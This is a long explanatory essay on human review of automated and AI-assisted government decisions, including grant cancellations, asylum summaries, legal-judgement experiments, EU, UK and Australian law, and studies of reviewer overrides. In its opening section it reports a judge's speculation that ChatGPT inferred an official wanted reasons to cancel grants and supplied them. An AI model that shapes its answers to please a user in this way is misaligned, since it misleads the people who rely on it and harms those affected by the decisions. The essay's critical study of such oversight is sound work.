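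The question made such answers likely, because almost any study of culture or history relates in some way to somebody's identity. A careful person might also have answered yes for a project to digitise African-American newspapers, but probably not for one on the history of plastics. Congress had specifically told the NEH to support work on minority cultures, so a feature that helped a project meet the law now counted against the project. The model could have read whole applications, but it did little more than Fox's word search had done.

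McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is speculation, but Fox could have tested it by also asking how each grant served the purposes Congress had set, then comparing the answers.

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, was not told that ChatGPT had produced the reasons in the lists of grants he received, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April 2025 he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding, but acknowledged that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and DOGE sent the termination letters under his name. Unlike Cigna's doctors, who did not open the file, McDonald read the reasons, but in practice he lacked the doctors' authority to stop a decision.

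ChatGPT's answers may have had little effect on which grants survived. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 of those awarded under Biden. An NEH official testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to end grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. When officials cancel nearly everything, almost any selection method produces a similar list. The model may have mattered more because it gave officials a quick way to attach a reason to each cancellation.

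In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. More accurate answers from ChatGPT would not have given DOGE that authority. McMahon's decision blocks the NEH from carrying out the terminations, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

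### An appeal with a sympathetic defendant

Lavingia and Fox withheld most of the text, so their tools are a poor test of what a model does with a complete case. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) provides a better test. Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had used in an experiment with 31 US federal judges. The appeal was based on a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

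The case came in four versions, with a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant and a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it. If precedent matters to a judge, she would uphold the decision more often when it follows precedent, whoever the defendant is. She would treat the two defendants differently under the same law if sympathy matters to her.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the earlier research had shown a similar pattern, while the professional judges had responded more to sympathy than to precedent.

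*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a blog post about the experiment, describes attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. GPT-4o had the facts that might have led a judge to be lenient, so missing information can't explain the result.

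It is harder to say whether the judges were right to respond to those facts. Posner and Saran reason that experienced judges are generally better at the job than students, so their departures from strict rules may reflect skill. But judges also respond to things that have no bearing on the case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study that found judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. An experiment can show that judges depart from precedent without showing whether they do so out of mercy or favouritism.

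The human sample was also small. If each judge decided one version of the appeal, only about eight judges saw each version. American judges may have felt less bound by the precedents of an international tribunal than by those of their own courts.

### Newer models

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and later models might behave differently. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner described a further experiment on choice of law, the question of which state's law applies when, for example, drivers from one state crash in another. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. But in the experiment, any departure from the law counted as a mistake, even though some legal tests are meant to allow discretion.

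Posner considered this consistency a possible weakness, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. The newer models appear less uniformly rigid on a different kind of test. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgement, classifies a model's answers as closest to a target judgement, to rigid application of a rule, or to discretion without a legal basis.

| Model | Target judgement | Rigid rule | Ungrounded discretion |
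|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

The three weaker models erred more often by ignoring the rules than by applying them too rigidly, so rigidity is not a fixed property of language models. When the researchers added a legal search tool, apparently to the Qwen model, the share of target judgements rose to 80.5%. Ungrounded answers fell to 1.6%, and nearly all the remaining errors were rigid ones. However, the scores measure agreement with reference answers, which depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a good exception.

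Later models also respond to some appeals to sympathy. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect than people, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. They showed a weaker halo effect, in which one favourable trait improves the view of everything else about a person.

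This work doesn't repeat the war-crimes appeal with newer models, so it can't show whether they would respond to that defendant. It does suggest that GPT-4o's strict formalism may be specific to that model and that case.

All of these tests also supplied the relevant facts in writing, and an office can't count on having them. Unless the nurse wrote it down, a model would have no record that an Arkansas client's husband had a bad back, and much of what Scott called metis is never written down. A model could be designed to ask the client questions, but the VA and NEH tools only processed existing text.

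### One standard for every file

A single model can at least apply the same standard to each file. Human decisions often depend on who handles the case, as they did with Allegheny's senior and junior hotline workers. *Generative Gap Filling* found that people disagreed on legal questions far more than models did. The models reached similar results even across different model families, settings and prompts.

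For a claimant, that is an advantage only if the shared answer is right. Suppose an agency has 10,000 files, and in 500 of them the applicant describes a threat in an easily misunderstood idiom. If many officials handle the files and each misreads such idioms one time in five, 100 applicants are harmed. If a model misreads them every time, all 500 are. The model could still be more accurate than the officials across all 10,000 files while failing almost everyone who uses such an idiom.

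Agreement between models also makes a second opinion less useful. If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong decisions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer is another model with the same blind spots, both could miss close to 20%.

One advantage of a repeated error is that an agency can correct it everywhere at once. After finding the misread idiom, it could change the prompt and run all 10,000 files again, whereas it would have to retrain officials one by one. But somebody has to look for both mistaken cancellations and missed ones. Revisions that only add cancellations, as those to the VA prompt did, will leave the mistaken ones in place.

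### Summaries of asylum interviews

An agency can try to limit these risks by leaving the decision to a person and using the model only to shorten the reading. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, does this with asylum claims. An official must decide whether someone would face persecution in their home country, often relying on an interview transcript of 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short document. It came into operation on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Norris, 2026). It uses GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing written with the campaign organisation Open Rights Group (Alsherif and Deen, 2026).

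The published accuracy figures come from a pilot two years earlier, described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed 9% for being inaccurate or lacking information. Officials who used the remaining summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on the transcript than a comparison group.

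The Home Office did not publish separate figures for false and missing information, or give examples of what the summaries left out. As Open Rights Group points out, nobody outside the Home Office knows whether the faults were more common for particular nationalities, languages or kinds of case. If they were concentrated among applicants who spoke a rarer language, the rate for those applicants would be much higher than the 9% average.

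The summaries also lacked references to the transcript. The designers had left these out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, and some officials said the omission reduced the time the tool saved. Six of the 26 survey respondents were not fully confident in the summaries. A second tool, which searches official information about applicants' home countries, did provide references, and only 5% of its surveyed users lacked confidence in its accuracy. The two tools do different jobs and both surveys were small, so the references may not explain the difference.

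Quality checks on a sample of decisions found no sign that the summaries made them better or worse. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty, so this comparison could not show what happens when an official relies on a faulty one. The specialists may also have missed some faulty summaries. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Context that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

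A member of parliament asked how the Home Office would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers now that the tool was in use. Norris replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a case, and pointed to regular quality checks and arrangements for reporting errors. He did not mention having specialists check each summary first, which they had done in the pilot. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to verify the model's output against its source. Both can be true, because a caseworker may read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

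Whether the summary affects officials' judgement depends on how it saves them 23 minutes. Several officials said that it refreshed their memory and helped them find their way around the claim, which could save time even if they still read everything. But if they skip pages that the summary makes seem unimportant, the model is partly determining which evidence they consider. None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed thought that the summary had influenced their decisions, but officials can't report being affected by the absence of a fact they never saw.

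Suppose an applicant gives two different dates for her arrest and explains 20 pages later that she was using two calendars. A summary that includes both dates but omits the explanation makes her look dishonest, even though it contains no false statements. References to the transcript would let the official check each date, but the official would have to keep reading to find the explanation.

The applicant would notice the omission immediately, but Alsherif and Deen say that applicants are not told about the tool and cannot see or correct its summaries. When Posner and Saran asked Claude, another language model, to write the blog post about their paper, the draft suggested that a model could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable. They added a note in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases. Unlike the applicants, they could correct the emphasis, because they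 had written the paper and saw the summary before anyone relied on it.

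## What the law requires of the human reviewer

The British government relies on officials to read the whole asylum file in case a summary is faulty. Laws on automated decisions rely on a similar human check. Some require only that a person take part in the decision, while others specify what that person must understand and be able to change. These laws can work only if reviewers have the time, facts and authority that many of the nurses, doctors and officials described so far lacked.

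### Decisions made "solely" by computer

The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a loan refusal might. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

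The right to give a point of view can help when nobody recorded an important fact. A loan applicant who missed two payments because her employer went bankrupt can explain this to a person, even if the form had no box for it. But she has to know that a computer refused her and ask for a review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to do this, and that the harm may already have happened before they get a remedy.

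The word "solely" also lets organisations avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The guidance did not settle what happens when one company calculates a score and another company's employee acts on it.

### When a score is already the decision

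The EU's Court of Justice answered that question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about them. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

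If the court had accepted this argument, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the lender's decision. The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

This test depends on how people use a score in practice. Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files, so under a similar test their signatures would probably not have been enough to make the denials human decisions. It would be harder to call Allegheny's hotline score a decision, because workers often departed from it.

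But the court set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. A lender that follows the score in 95% of cases may have careless staff or a very good score, so its override rate can't show whether reviewers are attentive. The applicant may also still need to persuade the lender after the ruling, because SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry or recalculate the score but can't grant the loan.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A bank with plenty of loan officers, for example, could let software decide loan applications and offer a human review afterwards. The Commission put this proposal in a separate bill from the changes to the EU's AI legislation that took effect in July 2026, and those changes did not amend Article 22.

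### A right to an explanation

A person who wants to contest a score first needs to know what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied to her data.

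The court did not think a complicated formula was enough, since few customers could understand one. It suggested that a company could instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have passed if its records had shown one missed payment instead of three. If she had in fact missed only one, she would know what to correct. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

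An explanation like this is most useful when a recorded fact is wrong. It can also show that the formula gives a fact unreasonable weight, though one customer will rarely have the evidence to prove it. If the facts and weights are defensible but the case calls for an exception, an explanation can only help her argue for one, and someone still needs the authority to grant it.

### The duties in Article 14

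The EU's AI Act has much more detailed rules about reviewers. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, their creditworthiness and their asylum claims. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

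Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results. Allegheny's hotline workers show that this is possible, since they made up for many wrong scores without knowing about the faulty database queries. But a worker handles one family at a time, so if a tool scores one ethnic group slightly too high, each result may look reasonable. Only someone comparing thousands of cases will find the pattern.

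Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act specifically mentions systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as bail scores do. A company could try to meet this duty with a training session or an on-screen warning, but Green cites research showing that automation bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to check the system. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took a more practical precaution by hiding the risk score from the caseworkers who review advance payments.

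Another duty is to enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly. Some workers in Douglas County, for example, misunderstood which records their tool used. Reviewers can misunderstand what a score means even when the company explains it accurately, so the company would have to test whether they understand it.

Reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. If its software counted as high-risk AI, a European agency that copied Australia's ban on changing home-care classifications might struggle to comply. But the Act requires this power, like the others, only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the agency could argue that equal treatment under a limited budget justified the ban. Even a clear right to override would not have helped Polish job counsellors much if changing a profile remained difficult.

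Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. In a benefits office, an official can stop one case, but the software can still repeat the mistake in the next. Usually, only senior managers can halt the whole system. In the Australian job-seeker case, for instance, only the head of the department paused the unlawful cancellations.

The Act adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers know only that the computer has found a match.

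Article 14 is mainly about how companies design systems. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article generally requires a reviewer to speak to the person concerned. An official may therefore have every power listed in Article 14 and still not know that a claimant's husband can't lift her because he has a bad back.

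Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues more broadly that Article 14 concentrates on one reviewer and one system, while good oversight also depends on colleagues, developers and the people affected. Professionals who see a confident-looking score may be less likely to ask a colleague for advice, and over time may become less willing to accept criticism. The child-protection teams in Colorado, which discussed the score together, lend this view some support, though the trial did not test the effect of teamwork.

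Article 14 also leaves out much of the software that has caused trouble. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 would almost certainly have fallen outside it, though Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to a similar scheme in Europe. The Act can also exempt a tool that only prepares material for someone else's assessment, unless it profiles people. An immigration department might try to use this exemption for a tool that summarises asylum claims, even though a misleading summary can affect how an official reads the whole claim.

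### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so an organisation can't escape the rules by having someone approve decisions without considering them. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to assess or predict something about a person.

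The Act also made it easier to automate significant decisions. Organisations can generally do so if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as someone's health or ethnicity, which would include many decisions about disability benefits. An organisation whose reviewers contribute nothing can therefore admit that its process is automated, stop paying for routine reviews, and provide a review only to people who ask.

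Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time and information for a proper review, or to approve arrangements that a court might have considered superficial.

In September 2026, a committee of both houses of the UK parliament concluded that the law did not protect people well enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs to be allowed and practically able to act on that view in the time available.

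If a regulator applied the committee's idea of independence so strictly that any influence from software counted as a failure, it would discourage the uses that seem to help. In Grimon and Mills's trial, child-protection teams saw the risk score before deliberating, and the children may have been better off as a result. The score presumably influenced those teams, but they could consult the records and reach a different conclusion.

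In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also considers who besides the reviewer should be responsible. It says AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products, which often can't identify the risks or prevent the harm. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent harm. But the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). The government had two months to respond to the committee.

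### Automated judgement in Australian disability support

Australia's government, by contrast, introduced a bill in 2026 to let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The scheme pays for help such as personal care and equipment for people with permanent and significant disabilities. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum defined these determinations as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

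The definition covers what European law is meant to reserve for people, or at least protect with safeguards. It also goes beyond the use of software in Australian aged care, where the department maintained that the rules fixed the result and left no discretion. The difference could matter in court. Officials cancelled 964 job-seekers' payments unlawfully because nobody had considered whether cancellation was appropriate. If the law had let a computer exercise that discretion, the government could have argued that the computer had done so.

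The government's case for the bill as a whole was mainly financial. The bill aimed primarily to slow growth in spending and participant numbers, and to strengthen fraud controls. Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) presents it as protecting the scheme for people with permanent and significant disability. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), the bill drew partly on an audit of the scheme's fraud controls. A supporter of automation could add the health department's argument from aged care, that a fixed standard prevents one generous assessor from spending money that someone else needs. That is a good reason to make rules consistent, but a weaker reason to let software make judgements that parliament has not reduced to rules.

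Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would let a minister automate decisions that ordinarily depended on human judgement, and make them harder to review. The organisation he co-directs, the Human Technology Institute (2026), told a Senate committee in May that the bill contained "hidden limitations" on internal and external review. It also examined the minister's power to extend automation without a new act of parliament, and a power for the agency's chief executive to substitute a decision. The chief executive's power is of little use to the official who meets the participant unless she can quickly refer a case upwards.

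These objections were to the original bill. AFDO (2026), a federation of disability organisations, records that the government introduced amendments on 1 July in response to submissions, calling them "targeted refinements". Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that the Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, with 36 senators not voting. The bill completed its passage the next day, and the NDIS (2026) confirms that the Governor-General signed it on 20 August. Weisenberger, who strongly opposed the law, claims that it removes the right of appeal. Santow and his institute had claimed only that review would be harder or more limited, which is a serious objection but leaves open the possibility of an appeal.

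iTnews reports that the Attorney-General is also leading work on general rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. The Robodebt inquiry had recommended such a framework. On 7 September the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Less than three weeks before she introduced it, Parliament had permitted computers to make such judgements in disability support, and senators were still trying to restore an assessor's override in aged care.

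### What 41 policies expect of reviewers

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined whether evidence supported policymakers' confidence in human review. He collected 41 policies, including laws, proposed laws and guidance documents. Ten of them dealt with risk scores in American courts and Allegheny County. Twenty of the 41 restricted decisions made solely by computer. Fourteen relied on human discretion, including Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. The other seven, including a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition, required "meaningful" human involvement.

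None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that a reviewer must understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and be free to disagree. Green argues that most research shows people fail to meet these expectations. Reviewers who are free to disagree often override good predictions and accept bad ones, and those who see an explanation may trust a wrong result more.

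Green concludes that these policies can do harm as well as fail to help. Requiring human review reassures people that a faulty algorithm is safe, so an agency can introduce one that the public would otherwise reject. He gives the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in a risk score but allowed judges to use it in criminal sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, since a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing.

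The court's reasoning about Loomis was weak, but a score can change some decisions without settling every one. In the Colorado trial, the teams with a score investigated different families, even though they often disagreed with it. Good oversight depends on whether people have a good reason to disagree with a score and can recognise when they do. The evidence on this is more mixed than Green's survey suggests. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges could not tell when they had a good reason to disagree, but Allegheny's hotline workers often could, as Green acknowledges. The favourable results from Colorado and Dane County appeared after he published his survey.

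Green also argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. This is persuasive when the same error keeps returning, as it did with cerebral palsy in Arkansas, but less so for rare facts like Meehl's broken leg, which even a very good formula will leave out. Still, an agency that expects its staff to correct a large share of the results is asking them to make up for a bad algorithm case by case.

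### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer can also take the blame for mistakes that other people made likely. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

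One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a relief valve the signal to close. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and cooling water continued to escape. People could blame the operators for misreading the light, but the designers had given them no direct indicator of the valve's position.

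Green describes a similar response after Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man whom a facial recognition system had incorrectly matched to a suspect. According to Engstrom's *The Automated State* (2024), Williams spent thirty hours in jail. The system's suppliers blamed the investigators, and so did the city's police chief, who said that facial recognition had not failed. The police department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had decided to use it.

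The detective was partly to blame, because he could have looked for more evidence before the arrest. Elish's idea is useful as long as it does not excuse people who had a real chance to prevent the harm. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information they needed, while a doctor at Cigna who signed 50 unread denials could have opened the files. But a manager who gives a doctor ten seconds for those 50 denials, or a police chief who adopts a system he knows to be unreliable, has more control over how often such mistakes happen than the doctor or the detective.

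A law can create a crumple zone if it requires a human reviewer but not the conditions for a proper review. An agency can praise its software as more consistent than officials, then blame an official for missing the software's mistake. According to Green, Austria's employment service described its algorithm for assessing job-seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. To hold the right person responsible, investigators need to know how much time the reviewer had, what information she could see, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software.

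### Reasoning that never reaches the court

Software can affect what a judge sees, so a judge may not correct everything a reviewer misses. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which the US Social Security Administration requires its disability examiners to use for initial decisions on claims. Talbert is a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, and his article is a personal opinion piece.

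Regulations require an examiner to consider up to five questions in order: whether the claimant is working, has a severe impairment, has an impairment that meets the criteria in an official list, can still do their past work, and could do other work. The software presents these questions on a series of screens with required fields. It then uses the examiner's answers to produce a standard explanation of the decision, which becomes part of the record for judges who hear appeals.

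The law sets the five questions, but the screens determine the order in which the examiner considers evidence and her options for explaining her decision. Suppose a warehouse worker has back pain and takes medicine that makes him drowsy. Neither alone would stop him from working, but together they make him miss four days a month. If a program had separate screens for pain and drowsiness but no place for missed days, the explanation would show that the examiner had considered both problems. A judge could not tell whether she had rejected the argument about missed days or never had the chance to make it.

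This case is invented, and Talbert's argument is more about what such software can do than how often it does it. But he shows that the agency has changed how a rule operates by changing eCAT. One update stopped examiners from inadvertently deciding claims under Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, which concerns people who can still do heavy work and generally points towards refusing benefits. The update may therefore have protected claimants from hasty refusals, so a fixed set of screens can prevent errors as well as hide them.

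Australia's job-seeker system is better evidence of the danger, because the agencies' quality checks missed the legal question that its screens had left out. In Talbert's other example, US immigration officials removed "release" from a detention tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. That change is easier to challenge because people can see which outcome is missing.

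American disability claimants have some protection against a poor initial explanation. If they appeal far enough, an administrative law judge considers the claim afresh and can hear from the claimant, so the warehouse worker could explain the missed days himself. But the standard explanation may persuade a claimant that the examiner considered everything, and if he accepts the first refusal, he never gets that hearing.

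Talbert wants agencies to disclose how mandatory systems order the questions, restrict the options and shape the official record. If a software change substantially affects the available reasoning or the results, he thinks agencies should consider whether they must notify the public and invite comments, as they usually must before adopting a binding rule. A judge in Arkansas struck down the home-care formula on similar grounds. Talbert would exempt minor changes to the screens, but someone would have to test the new version to know whether a change was minor.

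### Evidence before use

Green proposes that the main check come before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. Without this evidence, it could not use the algorithm. The agency would then publish its justification, and could proceed only after public review and approval.

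Australia's health department would have struggled to meet this requirement for its aged-care algorithm, because it had not trialled the final version. The sponsors of Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging in public. But a written justification is only useful if somebody checks it, and the sponsors might have left the lawyers' warning out of theirs, as the proposal to cabinet did.

Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, doubts that legislatures will impose demanding new rules of this kind. Automation causes some errors and corrects others, so supporters can answer every story of harm with one of improvement. He also warns that extra procedures can make a cautious government slower, and that wealthy groups can often use them better than poor ones. Rules limited to advanced AI would miss crude software that agencies have used for decades, while broader rules could cover almost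 everything a modern government does.

He would rather adapt existing administrative law. But he accepts that individual appeals do little to fix a systemic fault. Under Robodebt, for example, successful appeals did not stop the income averaging. He also accepts that American courts deliberately decline to review many enforcement choices.

Green's requirement also needs a fair comparison with the people whom the algorithm would assist or replace. If an agency has to prove that its software works but never examines its officials' unaided decisions, it may keep relying on officials alone even when they do worse, because nobody had to justify that practice. The proper test compares officials alone, the software alone and officials using the software. Grimon and Mills came close to this in Colorado, though they had to estimate how the score would have performed by itself.

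## Experiments on what makes human review work

Whether officials using software do better than the software alone depends on what share of their overrides correct its mistakes. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong output corrects it, while overriding a right one creates an error. If officials make n overrides and a share p of them reverse wrong outputs, they remove np errors and add n(1 − p), a net reduction of n(2p − 1). When both kinds of error are equally harmful, the overrides help only if p is above one half.

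Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers override 800 of them.

| Share of overrides that hit wrong outputs | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (overriding at random) | 80 | 720 | 1,640 |
| 40% | 320 | 480 | 1,160 |
| 60% | 480 | 320 | 840 |

Reviewers do four times better than chance when 40% of their overrides correct a wrong output. They override 32% of the wrong outputs and only about 5% of the right ones. But the software produces nine right outputs for every wrong one, so their needless changes still outnumber their corrections. To break even, they would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. That ratio would fall to a little over two if the software were wrong in 30% of cases, and rise to 49 if it were wrong in 2%. Better software is therefore harder for reviewers to improve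 on, which helps to explain why most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges made predictions worse.

The break-even point changes when some mistakes do more harm than others. If a correct override removes harm a and a mistaken one adds harm b, overrides help when the share that are correct, p, is above b/(a + b). Suppose wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one. Overrides that turn refusals into payments then help if more than one in five are correct, but those that turn payments into refusals help only if more than four in five are. An agency that accepts those weights could let reviewers overturn a refusal on their own but require a second opinion before they overturn a payment.

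### Reviewers in experiments

Many outputs are numbers, such as hours of care, and a reviewer can improve a number without getting it exactly right. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) studied a task of this kind. Its 292 participants, 54% of them students at ETH Zurich, estimated how American pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Each pupil's profile gave nine facts, including race, family background and favourite subject. A statistical model or another person supplied a recommended rank, and the two never differed by more than two percentile points. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

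Participants who could adjust the recommendation did so 63% of the time, even though the researchers had already filled it in. Their answers missed the true rank by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 in the other group. That loss is small, but their adjustments were also poorly targeted. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations and 64% of the rest, and made smaller changes when they adjusted the least accurate ones.

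The participants had the same nine facts as the model. When a recommendation was very inaccurate, the pupil had probably done much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and nothing in the profile would have revealed that. The experiment is good evidence against asking people to check a prediction using only the information the model used, but weaker evidence about someone who knows more, such as a nurse who has visited the client.

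Being able to make changes made participants more confident in their answers (48 out of 100, compared with 41), although the answers were slightly worse. It also made them more willing to choose the algorithm over an equally accurate person, which fits Green's worry that human review reassures people more than it should.

Reviewers may also follow advice selectively. In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

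Those participants were ordinary citizens. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published the work in 2023, they added an experiment with Dutch civil servants, who did not show the same pattern and if anything showed the opposite tendency. The researchers ran it soon after the childcare benefit scandal and thought that publicity about discrimination had made the officials more careful. Because the two groups differed in both occupation and timing, the comparison can't show whether officials are generally less prone to this bias or were more careful at the time.

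For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

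About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Dutch officials had far less information about the childcare benefit score.

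The warning did not make participants more sceptical. They were equally likely to follow either model, and human oversight did not prevent the generic model from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because participants could override its advice in favour of applicants they already preferred. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

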